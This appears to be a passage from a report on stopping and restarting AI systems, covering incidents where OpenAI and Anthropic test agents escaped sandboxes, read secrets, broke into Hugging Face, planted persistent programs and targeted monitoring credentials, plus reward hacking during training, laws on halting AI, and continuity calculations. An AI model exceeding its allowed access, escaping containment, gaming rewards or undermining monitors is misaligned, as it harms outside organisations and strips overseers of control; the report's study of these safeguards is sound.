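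That investigation had started with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin halting the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and took full control of a machine on OpenAI's network.

Anthropic's agents went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations because a partner's test machines were mistakenly connected to the internet, while Claude had been told it had no connection. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, at least 12 weeks before the review. Neither of the two organisations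 Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

In one of those tests, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the package registry's security system removed it. In another, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and said it found no further cases as severe.

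### An outage that was also a warning

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop its agents, but the staff responsible did not recognise how serious the problem was. Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal service that supplied software packages to the test machines. While repairing it, staff noticed unusual behaviour and opened a security incident. They removed exposed credentials, blocked one route to higher privileges and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

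This recovery would have met a recovery time objective (RTO) of two days, but the agents regained internet access through the rebuilt service 47 hours later and broke into Hugging Face three days after that. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

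Before switching the package service back on, staff should have been required to find out why agents had been using it so heavily. A business impact analysis (BIA) would have established how soon the tests needed the service, but it would not have set that requirement.

### What the companies paused and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the pauses that followed the break-ins. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

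| Company | What it paused | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; some still paused on 26 August | Each type of run meets new rules on isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
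| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs give more evidence that models behave as intended |
| Anthropic | Its own hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly, from 23 July | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation |
| Anthropic | Partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | From 23 July; running again by 31 August | Partners follow new safety practices |
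| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Staff review the task or install an updated monitor |

Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause. OpenAI's products stayed available to customers, and Anthropic's pauses covered only unreleased models. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, although it was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Many Astra runs therefore had to wait for the most secure environments.

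OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into those environments first and left the largest training run on hold, because it ranked work partly by how much risk each restart would add or remove. A ranking by financial loss would probably have put the training run first, since delaying it was expensive.

The restart conditions also differ in how easy they are to check. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm before each test that the sandbox has no unintended internet access and that the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it. Both conditions can be answered yes or no, whereas "more evidence" of good behaviour can't be unless the company decides beforehand how much evidence is enough.

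An earlier pause at Anthropic had a clearer condition for resuming. In April the company froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and returned those to training only after fixing them. However, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

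Training also needs a recovery point. In February, Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. Choosing a recovery point is harder when a fault grows slowly. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind its experimental model, so no single date separated good copies from bad ones. The company restricted access to the model's weights.

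OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) links the pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September and reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition.

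### What an agent leaves behind

An agent that stops mid-task can leave half-finished changes in other systems. Suppose it is copying 10,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 6,000. Staff have to find out which records it copied before they can finish the job or reverse it. If they restart the agent from the beginning, it may create 6,000 duplicates.

Some unfinished changes can remain dangerous after agents are paused. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI created connections that may have exposed part of its internal network to the internet and would have stayed open after the agents stopped. At Hugging Face, agents had installed a small program that checked for new instructions every five seconds and could have kept running after the agents stopped.

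Credentials can also remain valid after an agent is stopped. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. Ten days later, in a separate test, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier runs could not have prevented this, because the keys remained in storage and still worked.

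Staff may also miss a copy of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every run of the experimental model's family had been shut down. On 29 July, they found another version still in use and shut it down.

Finally, people have to check what the agents did, including in systems the provider does not own and cannot roll back. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At one minute per event, that would take one person about seven working weeks. OpenAI rebuilt an entire server cluster, along with its database and storage. All this counts toward the work recovery time (WRT), and the victim has to do much of it.

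### Why monitoring should stop last

Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. Agents also need to be shut down in sequence, but stopping them in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere.

OpenAI's staff began ending the test runs at 17:37 on 19 July. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 survived until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the stop began. Any agent that staff had missed could have used it. These events suggest the following order for an agent that is doing harm:

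1. Stop new agents from starting, so that none replaces those already running.
2. Cut the agents' network access and revoke their credentials.
3. Freeze the agents and save their logs and working memory.
4. Remove the accounts and programs they created in other systems.
5. Keep monitoring until nothing they left behind can still act.

If an agent is behaving well and staff are stopping it for another reason, they should let it finish its current step before the second stage. Otherwise it may lose its credentials halfway through a payment, and nobody will know whether the money was sent.

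The last step can be stated as a rule. If agent i stops at time Eᵢ, and its credentials or leftover programs can still act for vᵢ hours afterwards, monitoring has to run until at least

M = maxᵢ (Eᵢ + vᵢ)

Suppose staff stop one agent at hour 1 and revoke its credentials immediately. They overlook a second agent until hour 3, and its credentials work for two more hours, so monitoring has to continue until hour 5. If an agent has a one-year token that nobody revokes, monitoring has to continue for a year. The system that revokes credentials also has to keep running after the agents stop, because without it staff can only wait for the credentials to expire.

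Staff restore the service in the reverse order. An agent can run without monitoring, so the dependency rule alone does not require staff to restore monitoring first. If a company designs its agents to stop when monitoring fails, monitoring becomes a dependency, and staff have to restore it and its log storage before the agents.

One way to build this link is to give each agent a permit that expires after a few minutes unless the monitoring system renews it. If monitoring crashes, the permits expire and the agents stop, even if no one is on duty. A system outside the agent must check the permit before allowing access to tools and networks, since an agent that checks its own permit might ignore it.

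Monitoring also needs its own credentials. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. If monitoring fails while agents are running, the agents may have caused the failure, which is another reason to stop them until someone has found out whether they did.

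### How quickly a stop has to work

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI company's use of its own agents. It defines loss of control as the inability to "reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a working stop button is inadequate if it takes effect too late to prevent that harm.

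The requirement can be written as

D + C + S < W

where D is the time to detect a problem, C the time people take to confirm it, S the time to stop every copy, and W the time from the first detectable sign to serious harm. W limits a halt in the way that the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) limits an outage, except that it measures how long an agent can safely keep running.

In a paper published in June, before either company had disclosed a break-in, Carlucci and colleagues questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough, given how fast agents act. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. D and C could therefore total an hour.

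On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials to their shared message board 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data. An alert triggered by the extraction might have come too late to prevent the posting. If the 17,000 recorded events were spread evenly over the 48 hours of the weekend, they occurred at a rate of about 350 an hour.

An hour is enough if the warning comes early. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. In May, early warnings failed because the people who saw them did not alert the right colleagues.

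In some cases, Anthropic no longer waits for a person to step in. Its new monitor checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI is working towards a similar automatic shutdown for severe incidents. These systems can stop only what they detect, so staff still need a quick way to stop everything else.

A company also needs somebody with the authority to order a shutdown. In the public documents of AI companies, Carlucci and colleagues found one named role with the power to expand a model's use but none with the power to restrict it, and no named holder of the power to pause. Companies may have assigned these roles privately. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The paper also warns that everyday changes in how people work can gradually weaken safeguards.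 A company should therefore rehearse its shutdown regularly, as it would a fallback, and record how long the shutdown takes to reach every copy.

### The cost of needless stops

Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt agents that are doing nothing wrong. Perez points out that even an unnecessary press of an escalator's stop button can injure riders. Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, H the harm avoided by stopping immediately instead of waiting for a person, and C₀ the cost of a needless stop. An automatic stop is worthwhile if

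pH > (1 − p)C₀

Suppose an automatic stop saves $1 million (H) when the alert is genuine and costs $5,000 when it is not. The stop pays for itself if at least one alert in about 200 is genuine. If a needless stop costs $50,000, at least one in about 21 has to be genuine.

Engineers can reduce C₀ by stopping as little work as possible. Anthropic's monitor ends a single task, and OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by task or type of agent, so most other work can continue. If the system also saves an agent's progress, staff can resume a wrongly stopped task in minutes, but they cannot take back credentials that an agent has already published.

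If agents depend on monitoring, they stop whenever it fails. Monitoring that works 99.9% of the time would stop them for almost nine hours a year. A second monitoring system would cut this to about half a minute if the two failed independently, or to 53 minutes if they shared a tenth of their downtime. It would also add to the computing power needed for monitoring, which OpenAI already puts at about 20% of what the monitored models use.

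If monitoring fails, an agent that only drafts documents could continue and hold its drafts for later review, while one that can move money or change passwords should stop as soon as its permit expires. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly delayed research, so they are weak evidence that a hospital could tolerate a pause as well. An agent that orders medicines should also have an automatic stop, but only once nurses and doctors are ready to take over its unfinished orders.

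## Laws and proposals for stopping deployed AI and restarting it

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused their agents in the summer of 2026, each company chose its own conditions for restarting them. The US government had stopped Claude Fable 5 that June with an export-control directive, and no American law written for AI lets officials halt a running model. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven.

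Those seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly cut off a service or a customer's right to use it. The count slightly understates how common stopping requirements are, because 13 of the 40 are similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has one. Counting those 13 as one gives seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as the Texas vehicle code, which requires officials to suspend or restrict an unsafe automated vehicle.

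### The main rules and their status

The EU AI Act has been law since 2024. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to Perez, some of the authorities' powers to restrict or recall these systems take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the duties that apply to the systems.

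California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It had not passed by 26 November. That day, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office in January.

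AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe when they would hold back a dangerous model. These are in use but voluntary.

| Question | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | Kill switch bill | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt? | The organisation using the system, its provider and, through market rules, public authorities | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer |
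| On what evidence? | Usually a reason to think the system is risky or breaks the rules | Conditions the developer sets in advance | A listed type of incident | The developer's own risk assessment |
| What must keep running? | Nothing specific | Nothing specific, but the developer considers critical infrastructure | Nothing specific, but the Secretary considers critical infrastructure and backups | Nothing specific |
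| When may it restart? | No set test | No set test | No set test | No set test for a model already in use |

### Who may order a halt

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. The organisation using the system appoints people to oversee it, and they may press the button, but public authorities may not.

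Authorities can instead order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days. That is about three weeks, slightly longer than the public went without Fable 5, so the deadline suits a product recall better than an emergency. For general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

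Perez points out that the duty to act can fall on a company that cannot stop the system. If a firm puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, it becomes the legal provider. The company that still runs the underlying model must give the firm information and technical help, but under the Act this help is mainly for proving that the system meets the rules, not for stopping it.

Korea gives the power to more people, since the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no agency is in charge. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is clearer. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the competent state agency can also require a suspension.

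The American bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. The Secretary could order such a company to stop the model from answering, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. A developer with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than that each day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to comply. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

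The developers' frameworks deal mostly with models that have not yet been released. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances. Google DeepMind decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI promises to halt development at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Perez found that none of the three provides for halting a model that customers are already using. Microsoft's 2022 standard for its own AI products comes closer because it requires developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off features. They must also state how long either would take to reach every endpoint, a stopping time that an ordinary business impact analysis (BIA) leaves out.

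### What counts as enough evidence

In the EU, an organisation using a high-risk AI system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk. But the provider writes the instructions, and the organisation usually cannot inspect the model. The organisation must also report a serious incident to the provider before telling the authorities. Perez proposes that the organisation tell both at once and have access to the provider's test records.

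California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. Neither law gives the officials who receive the reports any power to stop the model.

The American bill lists four kinds of incident that would justify an order:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
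- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It escapes control, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill text Lieu posted is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a listed incident has occurred outside structured testing.

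Two events in 2026 show why this wording matters. The jailbreak that led to the June halt would probably not have qualified, because researchers found it by testing and the model harmed nobody. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a harder case because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. A clearer bill would specify whether the exemption still applies after an escape, since some of the most serious incidents that summer began as tests.

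### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez also studied real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%.

| What happened | Incidents |
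|---|---|
| No stop: nobody had the legal authority to require one | 506 |
| No stop: somebody could have stopped the system but did not | 340 |
| No stop: the necessary technology did not exist | 126 |
| A company or other private body stopped it | 76 |
| A government agency stopped it | 58 |
| A court stopped it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical safeguard stopped it automatically | 32 |

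Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident separately. In 80% of cases they agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% did they agree on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by personal review and by rules fixed in advance. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and found that five needed reclassifying.

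The 80% is not the chance that a dangerous AI system will keep running, because people report harm more often than they report a quiet, successful stop. Some incidents, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, were also over in moments, and withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child, and that incident is still among the 972.

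The finding that legal authority was the most common gap depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap because platforms had no duty to remove them. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. For agentic systems, the most common gap was technology, which was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to establish how often a company could stop a frontier agent. The study also doesn't report how long the stops took, what losses they caused users or when the systems restarted.

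### What has to keep running during a halt

SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water. According to Perez, it was the first proposal to account for the damage that stopping an AI system can do. But the bill left developers to weigh that damage, and they have a financial incentive to keep a profitable model running.

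The American bill moves this judgement to the government. When writing the rules on shutdown, the Secretary would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to require ways of moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The section on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement, and an order would only have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

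The company would have to notify customers of an order where practicable, but only the company could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force throughout, so a hospital that can manage without its AI for 20 hours would reach its limit long before the seven days ended.

Perez proposes requiring organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and utilities, to provide a minimum service during any AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Rules for each sector would set the minimum. The authority that orders halts would need a similar plan so that it could act without the systems it might have to stop.

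According to Perez, no current continuity or AI law imposes this duty. The impact tolerances of UK banks come close to it because they apply whatever the cause of a disruption. HIPAA is much further from it because the emergency plans it requires mainly protect patients' records.

A minimum also needs a time limit. In the earlier hospital example, the less practised staff could keep up with the three urgent scans an hour indefinitely, but the backlog of other scans would reach its limit after 20 hours. If a rule set only the hourly minimum, the hospital would comply even while its other patients waited for weeks.

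The duty would put most of the cost on the organisations that use AI, since they would have to keep enough trained staff even when the fault or government order has nothing to do with them. The best reason for accepting this is that only the organisation itself, such as a hospital, can arrange for its staff to take over.

### From limits on some users to full shutdown

A halt can be partial. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave an early account of graded responses to a dangerous model already in use. They drew on the way security teams handle cyberattacks.

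| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limit users | Block suspected abusers, or keep access only for approved customers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Limit capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers from retraining the model |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off the model's tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, switch off its computers, or ban its return until an independent review |

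Developers can combine usage caps, exemptions and fallbacks. In one hypothetical case, criminals and political operatives use agents built on a model to steal trade secrets and destabilise a small country. The developer caps requests for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and helps other critical users switch to a fallback. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards.

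In the other case, attackers can make the model reveal how to create an airborne form of rabies. The developer considers letting approved customers keep using the model but decides against it because the attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws the model completely and restores it only after testing the fix.

The approach works only while the developer controls access. Nobody can enforce these limits on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

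Lawmakers have adopted parts of the paper's approach. Since July 2026, Chinese providers of human-like chat services have had to limit functions or stop the service when they discover a major security threat. The American bill, which is not law, uses the paper's term and asks the Secretary to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Companies use many of the measures. Anthropic, for example, restored Mythos 5 to approved organisations first and diverts risky requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model. However, none of the 40 documents that Perez surveyed requires a company to plan the order in which it would stop a system's parts.

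### When a halted system may restart

The laws and proposals give the least detail on restarting. The EU AI Act requires a company whose high-risk system is dangerous despite meeting the rules to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk". This is a kind of restart condition, but the Act does not specify a test or who decides whether the system has passed. The American bill would require a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would make a restart possible. But an order would have no expiry date and would not have to state what the company must fix. A request to reconsider would count as denied if the Secretary did not answer it within five days.

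California's PAUSE Act, a much smaller proposal that did not become law, had the clearest restart condition. If a user of a companion chatbot showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the company, so the check would not have been independent.

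Perez proposes that every emergency order state the conditions for restarting the system and who may certify that they have been met. The order would also expire after a short period unless officials showed that it was still necessary. Expiry protects a company from an order that officials cannot justify or have forgotten. But it could allow a dangerous system to restart because a deadline had passed, which is the same weakness as a recovery time objective (RTO) without a restart condition.

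Some researchers propose processors that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. This is the reverse of a stop order that expires, which lets the system run if officials do nothing. The expiring order seems better when the danger is disputed, as it was with Fable 5, and the expiring authorisation seems better when a system has already caused serious harm.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers the extreme case of an AI that resists being stopped. Even after the AI is contained, hidden copies could start up again once people restore the networks and computers it used. Staff would have to remove the threat first, then restart other systems in a restricted "safe mode" while they checked them. Setting a deadline cannot guarantee that staff will finish this work.

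### When a service seems too important to stop

The best argument for continuity duties is that they make it easier to order a necessary halt. Gruetzemacher reasons that leaders are more likely to shut down a dangerous system if they know that people will still have food, medicine and power. The earlier test for a worthwhile halt compared the harm it prevents, pH, with the losses it causes, LT. If fallbacks remove a share f of those losses, the halt is worthwhile when

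p > (1 − f)LT / H

With the invented figures used for Fable 5, a halt was justified only if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than 3.6 percentage points. If fallbacks removed three-quarters of the losses from a halt, that threshold would fall to 0.9 points, and officials could act on weaker evidence. But a government that can halt AI with little disruption may do so carelessly, so rules on evidence and appeals are still necessary even when every customer has a good fallback.

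The opposing worry is that people will be unwilling to stop an AI service once it is called critical. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that few customers depended on either, and expect companies to be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many other products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. These arguments rest on reasoning and a few examples, and nobody appears to have measured how dependence affects the decision to halt a system.

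Badly designed exemptions would make the problem worse. The Pentagon would consider letting a unit keep Claude only if "no viable alternative" existed, so a unit that had prepared an alternative could not qualify. If a halt law had the same condition, a hospital would have a reason not to build a fallback, and an AI company could cite the hospital's dependence as a reason to leave its model running.

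Even so, refusing every exemption could kill people. If an ambulance service uses a model to direct its vehicles, cutting off access without warning will certainly cause delays, while the model may only possibly be dangerous. Whether an exemption is sensible depends largely on where the danger comes from.

Suppose a model has 1,000 customers, including 20 ambulance services. Leaving everyone connected causes an expected $5 million of harm a day. Without the model, each ambulance service loses the equivalent of $50,000 a day and each of the other customers loses $2,000. The table shows the total daily cost of each decision. In the middle column, some customers are misusing the model, and all 1,000 are equally likely to be doing so. In the last column, the model is dangerous wherever it runs.

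| Decision | Customers are the danger | The model is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone connected | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Stop it for all but the ambulance services | $2.06 million | $6.96 million |
| Stop it for everyone | $2.96 million | $2.96 million |

Exempting the ambulance services is the best option if the danger comes from customers, because it removes 98% of the harm and lets the ambulance services keep working. But if the danger comes from the model, the harm continues even though 980 customers have lost the service, which makes the exemption the worst option. An official who does not yet know the source of the danger has a strong reason to stop the service for everyone until it is known, provided the ambulance services can direct their vehicles another way.

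The most useful remedy is to protect the activity that depends on the AI instead of the AI itself. A business impact analysis (BIA) already makes this distinction. A law could therefore require ambulances to keep running without guaranteeing that any particular model stays available. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallbacks, staff who keep their skills, and tested procedures for switching. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers reserve the right to restrict a model in their contracts, so that customers expect restrictions and prepare for them.

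Exemptions could also last only as long as a customer needs to replace the model. If an ambulance service has shown in a rehearsal that it can switch in ten days, its exemption would last ten days, and a person would check each of the model's decisions during that time. A service that had never rehearsed might still get an exemption, because patients should not suffer for its managers' neglect, but it would have to explain to its regulator why it had no fallback.

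## A worked ranking of AI services

The laws and proposals for halting AI do not set the order in which a provider should restore its services after a failure, or the order in which it should stop them when a model behaves dangerously. A provider needs a ranking for each, because the cases of 2025 and 2026 involved two kinds of harm. Users were harmed by losing services in the outages of September 2026, while running systems caused the harm when ChatGPT became too flattering and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the Pentagon's removal of Claude involved both kinds, since officials took a working tool from its users to reduce some other danger.

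The ranking below is for an invented provider with eight services. Every figure for this provider, including the dollar amounts, probabilities and recovery times, is an assumption that a real provider would have to replace with its own estimate.

### Hourly loss and tolerable downtime

The maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the unacceptable loss B divided by the hourly loss L. If a fallback prevents a share f of the hourly loss, the formula becomes

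MTD = B / (L(1 − f))

Losing payment-fraud screening, for example, would cost $200,000 an hour without a fallback. The banks' older rules prevent half of that, which leaves a loss of $100,000 an hour. With a loss limit of $1 million, the MTD is 10 hours.

| Service | L per hour | f | Net loss per hour, L(1 − f) | B | MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | $480,000 | 0% | $480,000 | $960,000 | 2 hours |
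| Clinical triage | $500,000 | 60% | $200,000 | $800,000 | 4 hours |
| Payment-fraud screening | $200,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 hours |
| Customer service | $100,000 | 60% | $40,000 | $640,000 | 16 hours |
| Cyber-defence access | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $1.2 million | 24 hours |
| Coding agents | $150,000 | 80% | $30,000 | $900,000 | 30 hours |
| Consumer and companion chat | $50,000 | 60% | $20,000 | $960,000 | 48 hours |
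| The provider's research agents | $50,000 | 20% | $40,000 | $6.72 million | 168 hours |

L combines the losses of the provider, its customers and the public, and for triage it includes a money value for harm to patients. Monitoring earns nothing, but this provider runs no service without it, so the loss from a monitoring outage is the sum of the other seven net losses. Adding it to them would count those losses twice.

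A higher hourly loss does not always mean a shorter MTD. An outage causes larger hourly losses for cyber-defence access than for customer service, but cyber-defence users are large organisations that can absorb a bigger total loss than the small shops that rely on the customer-service model.

These amounts are small by industry standards. Eslamimehr (2026), in *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises*, cites a survey in which more than 90% of mid-size and large firms said an hour of downtime costs over $300,000. The invented provider is therefore much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Multiplying both L and B by 100 for every service would not change the MTDs.

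The formula also treats the fallback as if it started immediately. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), a model of losses from cloud outages, allows for a delay before a customer's backup plan begins. If the delay is u hours, and the loss has not already reached B by then,

MTD = (B − fLu) / (L(1 − f))

Starting the fallback an hour late cuts the MTD of fraud screening from 10 hours to nine. It cuts the MTD of triage from four hours to two and a half, because the triage fallback prevents a larger share of the loss. If nurses took more than 96 minutes to get organised, triage would reach its limit before the fallback started.

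Losses may also accelerate. Eslamimehr shows that when requests queue during an outage, their total waiting time grows with the square of the outage's length. Suppose this adds $5,000 × T² to the loss from fraud screening after T hours. The total then reaches $1 million after 7.3 hours instead of 10. If a regulator also imposes a $300,000 penalty once the outage passes six hours, the loss exceeds the limit at that point, so the MTD is six hours.

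Such details can affect decisions as well as deadlines. In one of Eslamimehr's examples, an airline must stop using a piece of software, and a simple estimate favours operating in a degraded state until the airline can use it again. The full model ranks that as the worst of the four options. Because the data is synthetic, the example shows that a simple estimate can mislead but doesn't show how often this happens.

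### Restoring services after a hardware failure

Suppose a power fault shuts down the provider's computing centre, but nothing is wrong with the models. Each recovery time objective (RTO) in the next table is the MTD minus the time needed for checks and catching up. Triage, for instance, needs one hour for this work, and customer service needs six hours to clear its backlog. The recovery point objective (RPO) covers only data. Staff restore the models to the version that was running before the fault.

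| Order | Service | RTO | RPO | Minimum level of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety monitoring | 1 hour | Near zero for logs | Check every action that affects another system |
| 2 | Clinical triage | 3 hours | 5 minutes | Identify the most urgent patients |
| 3 | Payment-fraud screening | 8 hours | 1 minute | Screen large payments |
| 4 | Customer service | 10 hours | 1 hour | Answer urgent messages and queue the rest |
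| 5 | Cyber-defence access | 20 hours | 15 minutes | Serve hospitals and utilities |
| 6 | Coding agents | 24 hours | 15 minutes | Suggest changes that a programmer applies |
| 7 | Consumer and companion chat | 44 hours | 1 hour | Offer a smaller model, with helpline details always available |
| 8 | The provider's research agents | 144 hours | 4 hours | Run safety research only |

Monitoring has to be restored first because the other services depend on it. Triage takes an hour to start and is due by hour 3, so monitoring must be running by hour 2.

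The provider can start restoring one service before it finishes another. Suppose that only 40% of its chips work at first, and that of all its chips, chat normally uses 40% and fraud screening 4%. Each 1% of the chips avoids a loss of $500 an hour if the provider gives it to chat, and $25,000 an hour if it gives it to fraud screening. Restoring fraud screening first delays chat very little, because it leaves 36% of the chips for chat. A service that has reached its minimum level can also wait for the rest of its capacity, which frees more chips while staff restore other services.

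### How published rankings compare

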